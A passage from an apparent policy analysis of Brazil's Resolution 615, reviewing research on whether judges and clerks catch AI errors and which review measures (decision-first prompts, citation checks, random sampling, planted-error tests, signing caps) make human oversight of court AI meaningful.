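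Under the current rules, the judge would clearly be responsible for that judgment. Articles 19 and 20 require the judge to do the review, whereas the annex lets any "responsible person" do the final check of a transcript. It would be unrealistic to read the articles as requiring the judge to repeat all of the clerk's work. A judge could reasonably rely on a clerk to check dates and names, but should open the precedents the result depends on and read the losing side's main argument in the original.

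A judge also needs to know which drafts came from AI. The mandatory log would contain this information, but the resolution does not require the system to show it to judges before they sign. Labeling the draft would be a small change, and it would have warned the judge in the ChatGPT case if the clerk had used the court's own tool.

Training also matters to human review, but it does not always reach the people who do the checking. Article 20 requires courts to train judges and staff before they use a contracted language model. Stringari Hansen and Santos Filho report that Paraná's judicial school has aimed its courses on writing judgments with AI at judges, while staff have had webinars on using AI in their daily work and some training in Copilot. Stringari Hansen and Santos Filho want the court to extend its courses to staff, interns and residents, and to give access to the tools only to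 people who complete them. That seems right, because an intern may be the only person who compares a summary with the whole file.

### Routine steps

Review is lightest for procedural acts, such as sending a notice or opening a tax enforcement suit. BR1 requires a responsible person to supervise these acts but does not specify how closely, and the exception in Article 2 suggests that the supervision can be light.

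Two tools in Rio Grande do Norte show how much a routine step can involve. The federal courts there use SAAJUS, which reads the petition and the debt certificate in a tax enforcement suit, prepares the first order and sends the case for signature. The state court's POTI searches for specific amounts in debtors' bank accounts, updates the value of the debt and transfers the frozen money to official accounts. With SAAJUS, a person still signs the order, though perhaps in bulk.

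The Blavatnik School of Government lists both as simple automation without an intelligent model. If that is correct, Resolution 615 may not cover them, because Article 4 defines an AI system partly as one that produces "probable" results, and a program that follows fixed rules does not obviously do that. It would be odd to require human review of a transcription tool but not of a program that moves people's money.

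Other law fills part of the gap because only a judge can order a bank account frozen, but the program could still identify the wrong person or miscalculate the amount. Before the money is transferred, a clerk could check the debtor's taxpayer number and the updated debt against the case file. Most checks would reveal no errors, so a court with thousands of cases might prefer to check every large transfer and a random sample of the rest.

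## Do people correct a machine when it is wrong?

The power to reject an AI's output protects the parties only if judges and clerks notice when the output is wrong. Psychologists have studied whether people notice a machine's errors since the 1990s, first with aircraft instruments. Later researchers studied risk scores in criminal courts and, recently, language models used by law students, benefits officials and judges. In most of these experiments, people missed some of the machine's errors. But people also reject a good deal of correct advice, and American judges who received risk scores often ignored them.

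### Bad advice and missed problems

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right. People who had it sometimes followed a wrong recommendation even though other instruments contradicted it (an error of commission). They also overlooked problems that the computer had failed to flag (an error of omission). People without the computer monitored the instruments better.

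A judge could make an error of commission by signing a refusal based on a date that the tool misread, or an error of omission by never looking for an argument that the tool's summary left out.

Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong directives and to miss problems that the computer had not flagged. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. A clerk and a judge work differently from a flight crew, since the judge usually sees the draft after the clerk has finished it. Still, these results are a reason not to count two signatures as two independent checks, and not to expect the training that Resolution 615 requires to solve the whole problem.

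### Wrong advice about guilt

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested how wrong AI advice affects legal judgments. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants, using seven witness statements for each. A defendant's statements all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. Its ratings matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

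Half the participants saw the AI's rating first and had to confirm or change it before giving their own judgement. The others gave their judgement first. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making up their own minds. Most AI tools in courts also show their output first, because the draft or label is already there when the judge opens the file.

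The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and each saw only one wrong rating, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a judge would make the same mistake. Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials there disagree with its rating 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates high risk go on to reoffend.

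The officials may approve whatever the system proposes, but the two figures do not prove it. The 18% concerns only prisoners rated as high risk. If RisCanvi rates most prisoners as low risk and is usually right about them, officials should agree with it most of the time. A better test would be how often they disagree with the high ratings.

Agudo and colleagues also describe experiments with the opposite result. In one, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and were told that the program was right 68% of the time. Only a minority changed their answers. That may have been sensible, since the program was wrong in almost a third of cases.

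### Judges who ignored the score

Virginia gives judges a score that predicts whether a person convicted of a felony will reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences, but that judges often departed from the accompanying recommendations. They detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but seemed to use the scores less over time.

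The judges had a reason for at least some of their departures from the score. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges have long been more lenient with young offenders because they consider them less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may fully agree with the prediction. Counting every such departure as a mistake assumes that the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime.

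In Kentucky, where judges use risk scores to decide whether to release defendants before trial, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found a larger gap between the tool's advice and judges' decisions. The release rate rose by 4 percentage points after a reform, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the tool.

The economist Albright found that Kentucky's judges responded to recommendations, though perhaps not for the reason that designers of such tools intend. Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976 and later added recommendations to the scores, according to a Minneapolis Fed account of Albright's work. The recommendations gave judges no new information about the defendant, but a recommendation of lenient bail still increased its use by 50%.

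Albright's explanation is that recommendations protect judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the tool advised release. Judges were also more likely to depart from a lenient recommendation when the defendant was Black than when a white defendant had the same risk score, so their freedom to override the tool disadvantaged Black defendants. Resolution 615 gives Brazilian judges no formal protection from blame, because they remain fully responsible for their decisions. In practice, though, a judge may still look worse for a mistake made by rejecting the tool's proposal than for one made by accepting it.

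### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Virginia and Kentucky introduced their tools statewide, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the advice from other changes at the time. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by running a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Shortly after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime.

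*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported preliminary results in which the risk score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. It found some signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. But it also found that decisions based on the score alone would generally have been worse than the judge's, whether or not the judge saw the score, which suggests that the judge was right to ignore much of its advice.

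Accuracy is hard to measure in such studies. Nobody can observe whether a person kept in jail would have committed a crime outside, so researchers have to infer what they can from the people who were released. This problem also affects claims that an algorithm would do better than the judges.

Averages can also hide large differences between judges. In one American bail system, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have overreacted less to dramatic events. Letting those judges override the algorithm is valuable, but a court that lets every judge do so could still make more errors.

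*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. American judges do not usually seem to follow risk scores blindly. But a judge who receives a risk score still has to hear the case and write the order, so a tool that drafts the order changes more of the judge's work.

### When people and AI do worse together

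Researchers have compared people, AI and the two together in many settings besides courts. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small difference. The combination showed losses on decision tasks and gains on tasks that involved creating content.

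Results also depended on who was better at the task alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives an example from the review, a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but people using the AI were right only 69% of the time. In a bird identification task, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

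A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the machine. If so, human review in court should work best where judges are better than the tool, such as when assessing a witness, and worst where the tool is better. The ban requires that people be able to review every AI tool in the courts it covers, however accurate the tool is, so it also relies on human review where that review may work worst.

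Comparing people who use AI with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, is a strict test. People with AI generally did better than people working alone, which is the more useful comparison for a court that does not intend to let the machine decide. The experiments are also old for this field. The search covered January 2020 to June 2023, according to an abstract reprinted by The Living Library, so very few of them could have tested a language model like those that courts now use.

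### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

The strongest recent experiment comes from a project with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. The task was to review requests for default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant never responds. Companies that buy old debts file many of these requests, and errors are easy to miss because there is no defendant to object. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes for each case.

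*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a debt that was too old to sue for, and that the amount should have been lower in another 10%. People made these errors without help from AI, so human review of AI has to be compared with courts that make such errors rather than with a perfect court.

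Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that checks each case against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it finds passages in the file, proposes "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and gives a short explanation with links to the passages. They recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave each 12 real cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Half the study was done with the assistant and half without it, which produced 204 reviews in each group. Other law students had already established the right answers separately from the experiment, with three checking each case.

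| What the reviewer had to check | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and whether the suit was in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Who had owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Whether the amount requested matched the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
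| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |

Students with the assistant were more accurate on all seven requirements, by 5.3 percentage points on average, and took about 26% less time. On six of the seven, they were also more accurate than the AI alone. That advantage was only one to three points and could be due to chance, but it goes against the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, in which people working with an AI that is better than they are do worse than the AI alone.

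The students caught most of the AI's mistakes. They also accepted some that students without the AI would have avoided, and this happened across the requirements. They gained more from following the AI's correct advice than they lost by accepting these mistakes.

Based on a rough count from the published figures, students missed about 22 of 89 defects without the assistant and about 14 with it. Over the same cases, the number of times they rejected something valid roughly halved, from around 145 to fewer than 80. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms. This means the company that bought the debt has to refile less often, so it benefited more than debtors, who also benefited.

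On the requirement where students did worse than the AI alone, using the assistant still made them much better at protecting debtors. With it, they noticed 17 of 18 requests for more money than the complaint had asked for, compared with 11 without it, but they also raised more false alarms. An unnecessary query and an excessive judgment count as equally bad in an overall accuracy score, though a court probably should not weigh them equally.

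The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, the model that chose the wrong state's law in every Wyoming run in Posner and Saran's experiment. GPT-4.1 did much better here, where it mostly had to find dates and amounts in a file of about 55 pages and show where they were. A reviewer can check a date in seconds by following the link.

The students worked in easier conditions than court staff do. They had more time, an explicit checklist and only one session, which gave them less opportunity to get bored. They were also beginners. Experienced staff might be better at noticing when the AI is wrong, or they might be more inclined to trust it after a few hundred correct answers. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which should help to settle this.

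### Editing what a model wrote

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to drafting. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, benefits adjudicators in Colorado write follow-up questions to both. Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims, alternating weeks with and without a language model that drafted these questions. Six senior reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing who had written them or whether the model had been used.

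The adjudicators liked the tool, and all eight said they would use it at least sometimes. Yet it saved them only four seconds per questionnaire on average, a difference that could easily be chance, and the reviewers saw no improvement in quality. All eight adjudicators also said they found it important to edit the drafts. The tool seems to have sped up simple cases a little, but in complex ones editing used up the time saved on drafting.

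This is encouraging evidence that people review a draft when they have time, but it is bad news for a court that hopes to save that time. The effect also varied between adjudicators. Two said the tool often included topics they would have missed. Their questionnaires had been weaker than their colleagues' without the tool, but the difference disappeared when they used it. Two people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that weaker staff may gain most from a draft.

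AI summaries do not always save time. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints to work on, some with AI-written summaries and others with AI highlighting in the original text. Highlighting cut the time students took by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while summaries affected neither time nor quality. Perhaps students with a summary read the full complaint anyway. That is what the CNJ would want, but it would mean the summary was of little use to them.

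### Pakistan's judges get a chatbot

The largest experiment involved 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half of the country's total. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) gave most of them JudgeGPT, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected to more than 128,000 Pakistani rulings. One group received the assistant and training in using it for judicial work. A second group received the assistant and only a general course on technology and law, and a control group received the general course without the assistant.

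Courts with more trained judges closed more cases. Raising the share of judges in the trained group from zero to the median district's level, about 20%, added 1,848 closed cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per case did not rise. A language model compared the judges' earlier and later rulings and rated the later ones better in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers broadly agreed with its choices.

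These results are good news for people who fear that AI will make judges careless, but the evidence is indirect. Appeals are a weak measure of error, because a losing party may lack the money to appeal or may not notice the mistake. Figures on how often higher courts reversed the rulings won't be available for years. The size of the effect is also a little hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges accounted for the whole 6.3% increase, each of them must have closed around 30% more cases while sending the assistant roughly five requests a week.

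The chat logs are more directly relevant to the ban. Nearly 60% of requests asked for an explanation of the law or procedure, and about a fifth asked the assistant to write or edit something after the judge had reached a conclusion. In the remaining fifth, judges handed over part of the judging, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an order with hardly any instructions. The logs do not show what the judges did with the answers. A judge who asked for a decision might have read it sceptically and rejected it, or copied it into the judgment.

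Training led the judges to use the assistant more for improving and summarising text and less for open questions, whose answers are harder to check. Mehmood and colleagues did not plant errors in the assistant's answers to count how many the judges caught, so even this experiment with real judges only partly shows whether people correct a machine when it is wrong.

### Why prose is harder to check than a score

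A risk score is one number, which a judge can compare with their own impression of the defendant. A draft judgment contains dozens of statements about facts and law, and the reasoning that connects them. If 40 statements need checking and each takes a minute, the review takes 40 minutes, nearly all the time an average Brazilian judge has for a case.

A judge who receives only a score must also write the reasons for the decision. While trying to explain why a pension should be refused, the judge may find that the evidence is too thin. A draft already includes reasons, so the judge can skip the step that would have exposed the mistake.

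Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its wrong recommendations. Links to evidence seem to work better, which is why their own assistant quotes the file. A quotation gives the reader more to check than an explanation does.

Citations to case law are somewhere in between, because a case can exist without supporting the draft's point. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking a commercial legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool may answer that the courts are divided and cite a case as accepting the defence under certain conditions when it does not.

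Software also has difficulty catching errors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a test of automated citation checkers on legal briefs with planted errors. The checkers reliably found citations to cases that did not exist, but they did not reliably find misdescriptions of real cases. The checker that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones, so a clerk who used it would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

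A confident tone is also not much of a guide to whether an answer is right. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law and counted the answers that were wrong but highly confident. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT and 31.7% for Meta AI, which rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average.

The same researchers asked 380 Indian law students how much they verified AI output. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. People may start checking after a machine's error embarrasses them. But the causation could also run the other way, since students who never check are unlikely to find a fake.

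### What carries over to a busy Brazilian court

Time is the most obvious difference between these experiments and a Brazilian court. A Brazilian judge has about 45 minutes per case and a staff of about fifteen, while a research attorney in Los Angeles has four minutes. Brazilian courts could probably get results like those in Los Angeles for narrow checks in routine suits, such as whether a tax debt is too old to collect. But a contested judgment has no list of seven requirements to check it against, and no experiment described here asked judges to find errors in a complete draft of one.

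A court may also fill any time the tool saves with more work. Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes (2026), in *IA e Produtividade Judicial*, studied MIDAS at the state court of Ceará. This AI tool groups similar judicial decisions so that staff can prepare the resulting notices and orders in batches. In a pilot with 62 staff in Fortaleza, those with MIDAS produced 37% more documents a day, and the average time per document fell from about 16 minutes to 12. Days on which one person handled more than 100 documents became noticeably more common, and on such days each document gets less than five minutes.

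Pierri and colleagues measured output but not errors. They argue that a bad grouping can only waste time, because it does not affect the outcome of a case and staff remain in control, but this depends on staff noticing the mistake. MIDAS saves time by letting staff analyse a group once instead of reading every decision in full, so a decision in the wrong group could easily lead to the wrong notice, and the defendant may then miss a deadline.

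Higher stakes should make judges more careful than students working for a gift card. However, people in experiments know that someone is watching, so routine checking is likely to be worse than any of these experiments suggest. In Colorado, reviewers compared the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial with those the agency had originally sent for the same claims. They preferred the trial questionnaires by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually good, but they also had no backlog and knew that someone would grade their work.

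Brazilian judges know far more law than the students in Los Angeles, which should help them notice a bad legal argument. It will help less with a wrong date or a missing document, which they can only catch by checking the file. Expertise does not fully protect people from AI errors in other fields either. Wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced were the most likely to follow them.

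Attitudes and effort may matter as much as knowledge. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors. Participants were more likely to accept wrong figures when they had to correct the ones they flagged. Judges are in the same position with every AI draft, because they have to write a replacement if they reject it.

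The error rate probably makes the largest difference. The AI in Agudo and colleagues' experiment was wrong in one case out of three. In Los Angeles, the AI was wrong on about 7% of requirements, so a student who had seven to check met an error in roughly every second case and had good reason to stay alert. A tool that proposed the wrong result in 2% of cases would give the average Brazilian judge about 47 wrong drafts a year, or one every five working days, which is probably too few to keep anyone alert.

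Such a judge could also do harm by being too suspicious. A judge who caught 30 of the 47 wrong drafts would reduce the total number of errors only by introducing errors into fewer than about 1.3% of the 2,319 correct ones. The American bail studies suggest that some judges could do this and many could not, though a judge reading the case file has better grounds for overriding a draft than a bail judge has for overriding a prediction of a stranger's behaviour.

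## What makes review more than a signature?

If many people cannot tell a machine's good outputs from its bad ones, a rule that requires human review may protect nobody and make a poor tool look safe. Green (2021) makes this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress officials' discretion to depart from the machine's output, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

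According to Green, research gives little reason to think that people can do what these policies ask. People tend to override correct outputs, and they keep deferring to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to verify the outputs. The policies also do harm, because an agency can defend a tool it does not trust by pointing to the official who checks it. In Green's example, a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the risk scores used in sentencing but let judges use them as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score, but Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may not change any decision.

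Most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and other predictions, and some newer results are better. The law students in Los Angeles, for example, made fewer mistakes with an AI assistant than without one. But even when reviewers are useful, a court may have a false sense of security if it relies on them without finding out how many errors they catch.

Before agencies adopt a tool, Green would require them to publish evidence that the people who will oversee it are able to do so. Green would also let the public or an elected body reject the plan. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using a tool that needs frequent overrides.

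### Who takes the blame

A reviewer can also be blamed when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred from another reading that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, though the designers had left out the indicator and the managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a troublesome pipe.

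A judge has more control than those operators because the judge can open the case file. Still, Resolution 615 makes the judge fully responsible for an AI-assisted decision, while other people choose the tool and set the productivity targets. If an AI summary omits a document and the judge has three minutes for the case, disciplining the judge changes neither the tool nor the target.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that lawmakers often add people to automated decisions badly, but they don't argue for or against including a person in any particular decision. They say lawmakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and overlook the new weaknesses of the combination. The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

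"Humans in the Loop" recommends deciding what the person is for and then regulating the whole arrangement, including the screen, the staffing and the training. It lists nine roles, which need different kinds of support. Someone who is there to correct errors needs time and the evidence, while someone who is there to slow the process down only has to take a while. A Brazilian judge has to correct errors, give reasons and answer for the result, and being able to edit the AI's output is not enough for any of these.

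*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Few of the measures that courts might try in support of review have been shown to do this with real judges, so most of the evidence comes from other people doing other tasks.

### Deciding before seeing the output

A judge could record a provisional result before seeing the tool's. With a drafting tool, two lines might be enough, such as "The pensioner wins because the signature does not match." The tool would then write on the judge's instructions, which also helps keep the use in the low-risk class. But the judge has to study the file first, so the tool saves only the writing time.

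Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 people recruited online. The participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

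When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away picked the correct ingredient 8% of the time. Adding one of the three obstacles raised that to 27%, still well below the 49% for people who had no AI on the same meals. It also reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%.

Over all the meals, the obstacles made almost no difference (people were right 57% of the time with them and 56% without). A rough calculation from these averages suggests this is because people facing an obstacle did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% instead of 72%. They seem to have become better at spotting errors but also more suspicious in general. That tradeoff would suit a court that fears a wrongly refused pension more than a delay.

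The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to waiting. In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, however, wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before forming their own view, which is a reason to decide first. Recording a first opinion also lets the court see how often judges change their minds after reading the machine's answer.

### Prompts that force a pause

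A wait or a question on the screen takes much less time. Thirty seconds on each of the average judge's 2,366 cases comes to about 20 hours a year. But people dislike these interruptions. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

A newer test on written drafts was less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

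People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who answered the "what if" question, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions prompt. But no group given a prompt was measurably better at catching errors than the group given none. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no prompt. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful. A court should therefore test a prompt before imposing it on everyone, and should not judge it by asking users whether it helps.

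### Links, citation checks and explanations

A link from each statement to a page of the file makes checking quicker. If a draft contains 40 statements and links cut each check from a minute to 15 seconds, the review takes ten minutes instead of forty. The developer has to build the links, and someone still has to open them.

Experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing sources made people less likely to rely on a model's wrong answers. However, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which sources made people more confident in AI answers, which is dangerous if the sources are bad. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) traced citations in ten models' answers to 11,200 real questions and found that 30.6% of the citations distorted the source. The rate varied mostly by which company supplied the model, so a court's choice of supplier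 matters. Those models searched for their sources, whereas a court tool can be limited to the case file, where a clerk can check the citations.

Software can do part of the checking. The system in *CiteAudit* (2026) finds the original of a scientific reference and reports a wrong title or author. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tested eight language models on nine kinds of citation error, and the models made mistakes mainly where they had to understand the meaning. This matches the earlier test on legal briefs. But models with downloadable weights did as well as the best closed ones, so a court might be able to run a checker on its own servers without sending confidential files to a company. The court should tell judges that a green tick means only that the case exists, or they may think it means the case supports the point.

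Explanations are a weaker safeguard because they can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Green also cites a study in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing its errors. In the meal experiment, the people who got 8% right also had explanations. The access to premises and method promised in Article 32 may still help a party or an auditor challenge a result, even if it doesn't help a hurried judge catch a mistake.

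### Training and practice

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training with drafts that the trainers know to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A court might therefore show judges the tool's worst failures on the first day, before they have seen many good drafts and begun to relax. This takes a few hours of each judge's time, plus the work of preparing the examples.

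People may also lose the skill they need to check AI outputs. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (a type of growth) in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort might explain some of the fall.

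US rules require airline pilots to make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days. A court could similarly have judges and clerks write a few rulings a month without AI. Those rulings would take longer, and nobody seems to have shown that such a routine maintains legal skills, but the precaution would add fairly little work.

### Limits on bulk signing

A court could remove the "sign all" button for rulings that depend on individual facts and keep it for identical orders. It could also cap how many drafts a judge may sign in a day. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software development, gives a sensible rule for the cap: the time available must exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. At ten minutes a draft, a judge can review 48 in an eight-hour day, so 200 drafts would take more than four days.

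That is a serious drawback in courts with 75 million pending cases. The evidence for a cap is also indirect. A cap gives judges time to read but cannot make them read, and a judge may still rush through the permitted number of cases and stop work early. A cap would work better if the court also changed its targets, so that a judge who rejects a bad draft and writes a new ruling does not look unproductive.

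### A second look at a random sample

Another judge or a senior clerk could reread a random tenth of the signed rulings. This corrects few mistakes directly. If 20 of 1,000 rulings are wrong, a second reader who checks 100 and misses nothing will find two errors on average, and the reading will take 33 hours at 20 minutes a ruling. The sample is more useful for estimating the error rate, though with two errors in 100 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Judges may also read more carefully if they know someone might check their rulings.

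The second reader may also be wrong. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians rated the same 50 medical AI decisions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and only 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. Judges would probably agree more about a wrong date than about weak reasoning, so second readers should have a list of specific defects to look for.

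The sample should include drafts that no automatic checker has flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated error checks in the US food assistance programme. In the simulation, 17 jurisdictions met the target when staff reviewed only the cases that AI flagged and corrected 60% of the real errors among them. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 24 did. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but a checker that cannot recognise a kind of error will never flag it, however well people handle its flags.

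### Measuring reliance

The easiest way for a court to measure review is to count how often judges override the tool. European and British regulators have suggested that a decision should count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But people may agree simply because the algorithm is right. GPT-5 followed the law in every run of Posner and Saran's experiment, so a judge reviewing those results would have had nothing to correct.

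Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain serious errors and judges reject 30 drafts. The override rate is 3% whether all 30 contained errors or the judges rejected 30 correct drafts and signed all 50 bad ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight.

The number of drafts judges reject is more informative when compared with the tool's own error rate, which the court can estimate by having people check a sample of its first drafts. If the error rate is 5% and judges reject only 10 of 1,000 drafts, they must have missed at least 40 errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats anyone who never overrides an imperfect machine as not reviewing. That is too harsh when a judge has read only a few drafts. If one draft in 1,000 is wrong, a careful judge who reads 100 has about a 90% chance of finding nothing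 to reject.

The court should separate changes to facts, law or outcome from changes to wording when it compares the AI's first drafts with the signed texts. Otherwise, a judge who only corrects punctuation will seem to be reviewing carefully. Someone should also read a sample of the cases where judges overrode the AI to check whether the judges were right.

A judge who approves a ten-page ruling after three seconds has not read it, so the time spent on a draft can prove neglect. It can't prove careful review, because a judge who has the draft open for forty minutes may be studying it closely or may be away from the desk. If judges know that the court monitors the time, some will leave drafts open to make their reviews look longer.

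The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to plant known ones. Gan and Gan suggest this for cases where natural errors are too rare to test people on. A court could prepare drafts for closed cases with settled answers, then insert a false precedent in one, change a date in another and omit an argument from a third. It would mix these with clean drafts and count both the planted errors reviewers catch and their false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected every draft would catch every error.

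Such a test shows only whether judges catch the kinds of error the court thought to plant. Those errors have to be clear-cut, because the clinicians agreed so little. The test drafts must never reach a real party, so the court should use dummy files or block the signature. Judges may resent being tested, but the test would be less of a trap if the court told them beforehand to expect one, without saying when.

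### A thousand drafts

If a tool makes a serious error in 5% of its drafts and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, then 50 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong, reviewers correct 30, and judges sign 20 wrong decisions. At ten minutes a draft, reviewing all 1,000 takes about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour days.

If the reviewers caught only 30% of the errors in the same time, judges would sign 35 wrong decisions. At 80% they would sign 10, and at 90% they would sign 5. Halving the tool's error rate would also cut the number of wrong decisions signed from 20 to 10 with no extra review, if reviewers stayed as alert. This supports Green's view that agencies should fix a bad tool before asking people to compensate for it.

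More time should also help, but each extra minute probably helps less than the one before. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If ten minutes gives a 60% chance, κ is about 11 minutes, and the rest follows:

| Time per draft | Errors caught | Wrong decisions signed | Total review time |
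|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.5% | 50 | 50 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 37% | 32 | 83 hours |
| 10 minutes | 60% | 20 | 167 hours |
| 20 minutes | 84% | 8 | 333 hours |
| 30 minutes | 94% | 3 | 500 hours |

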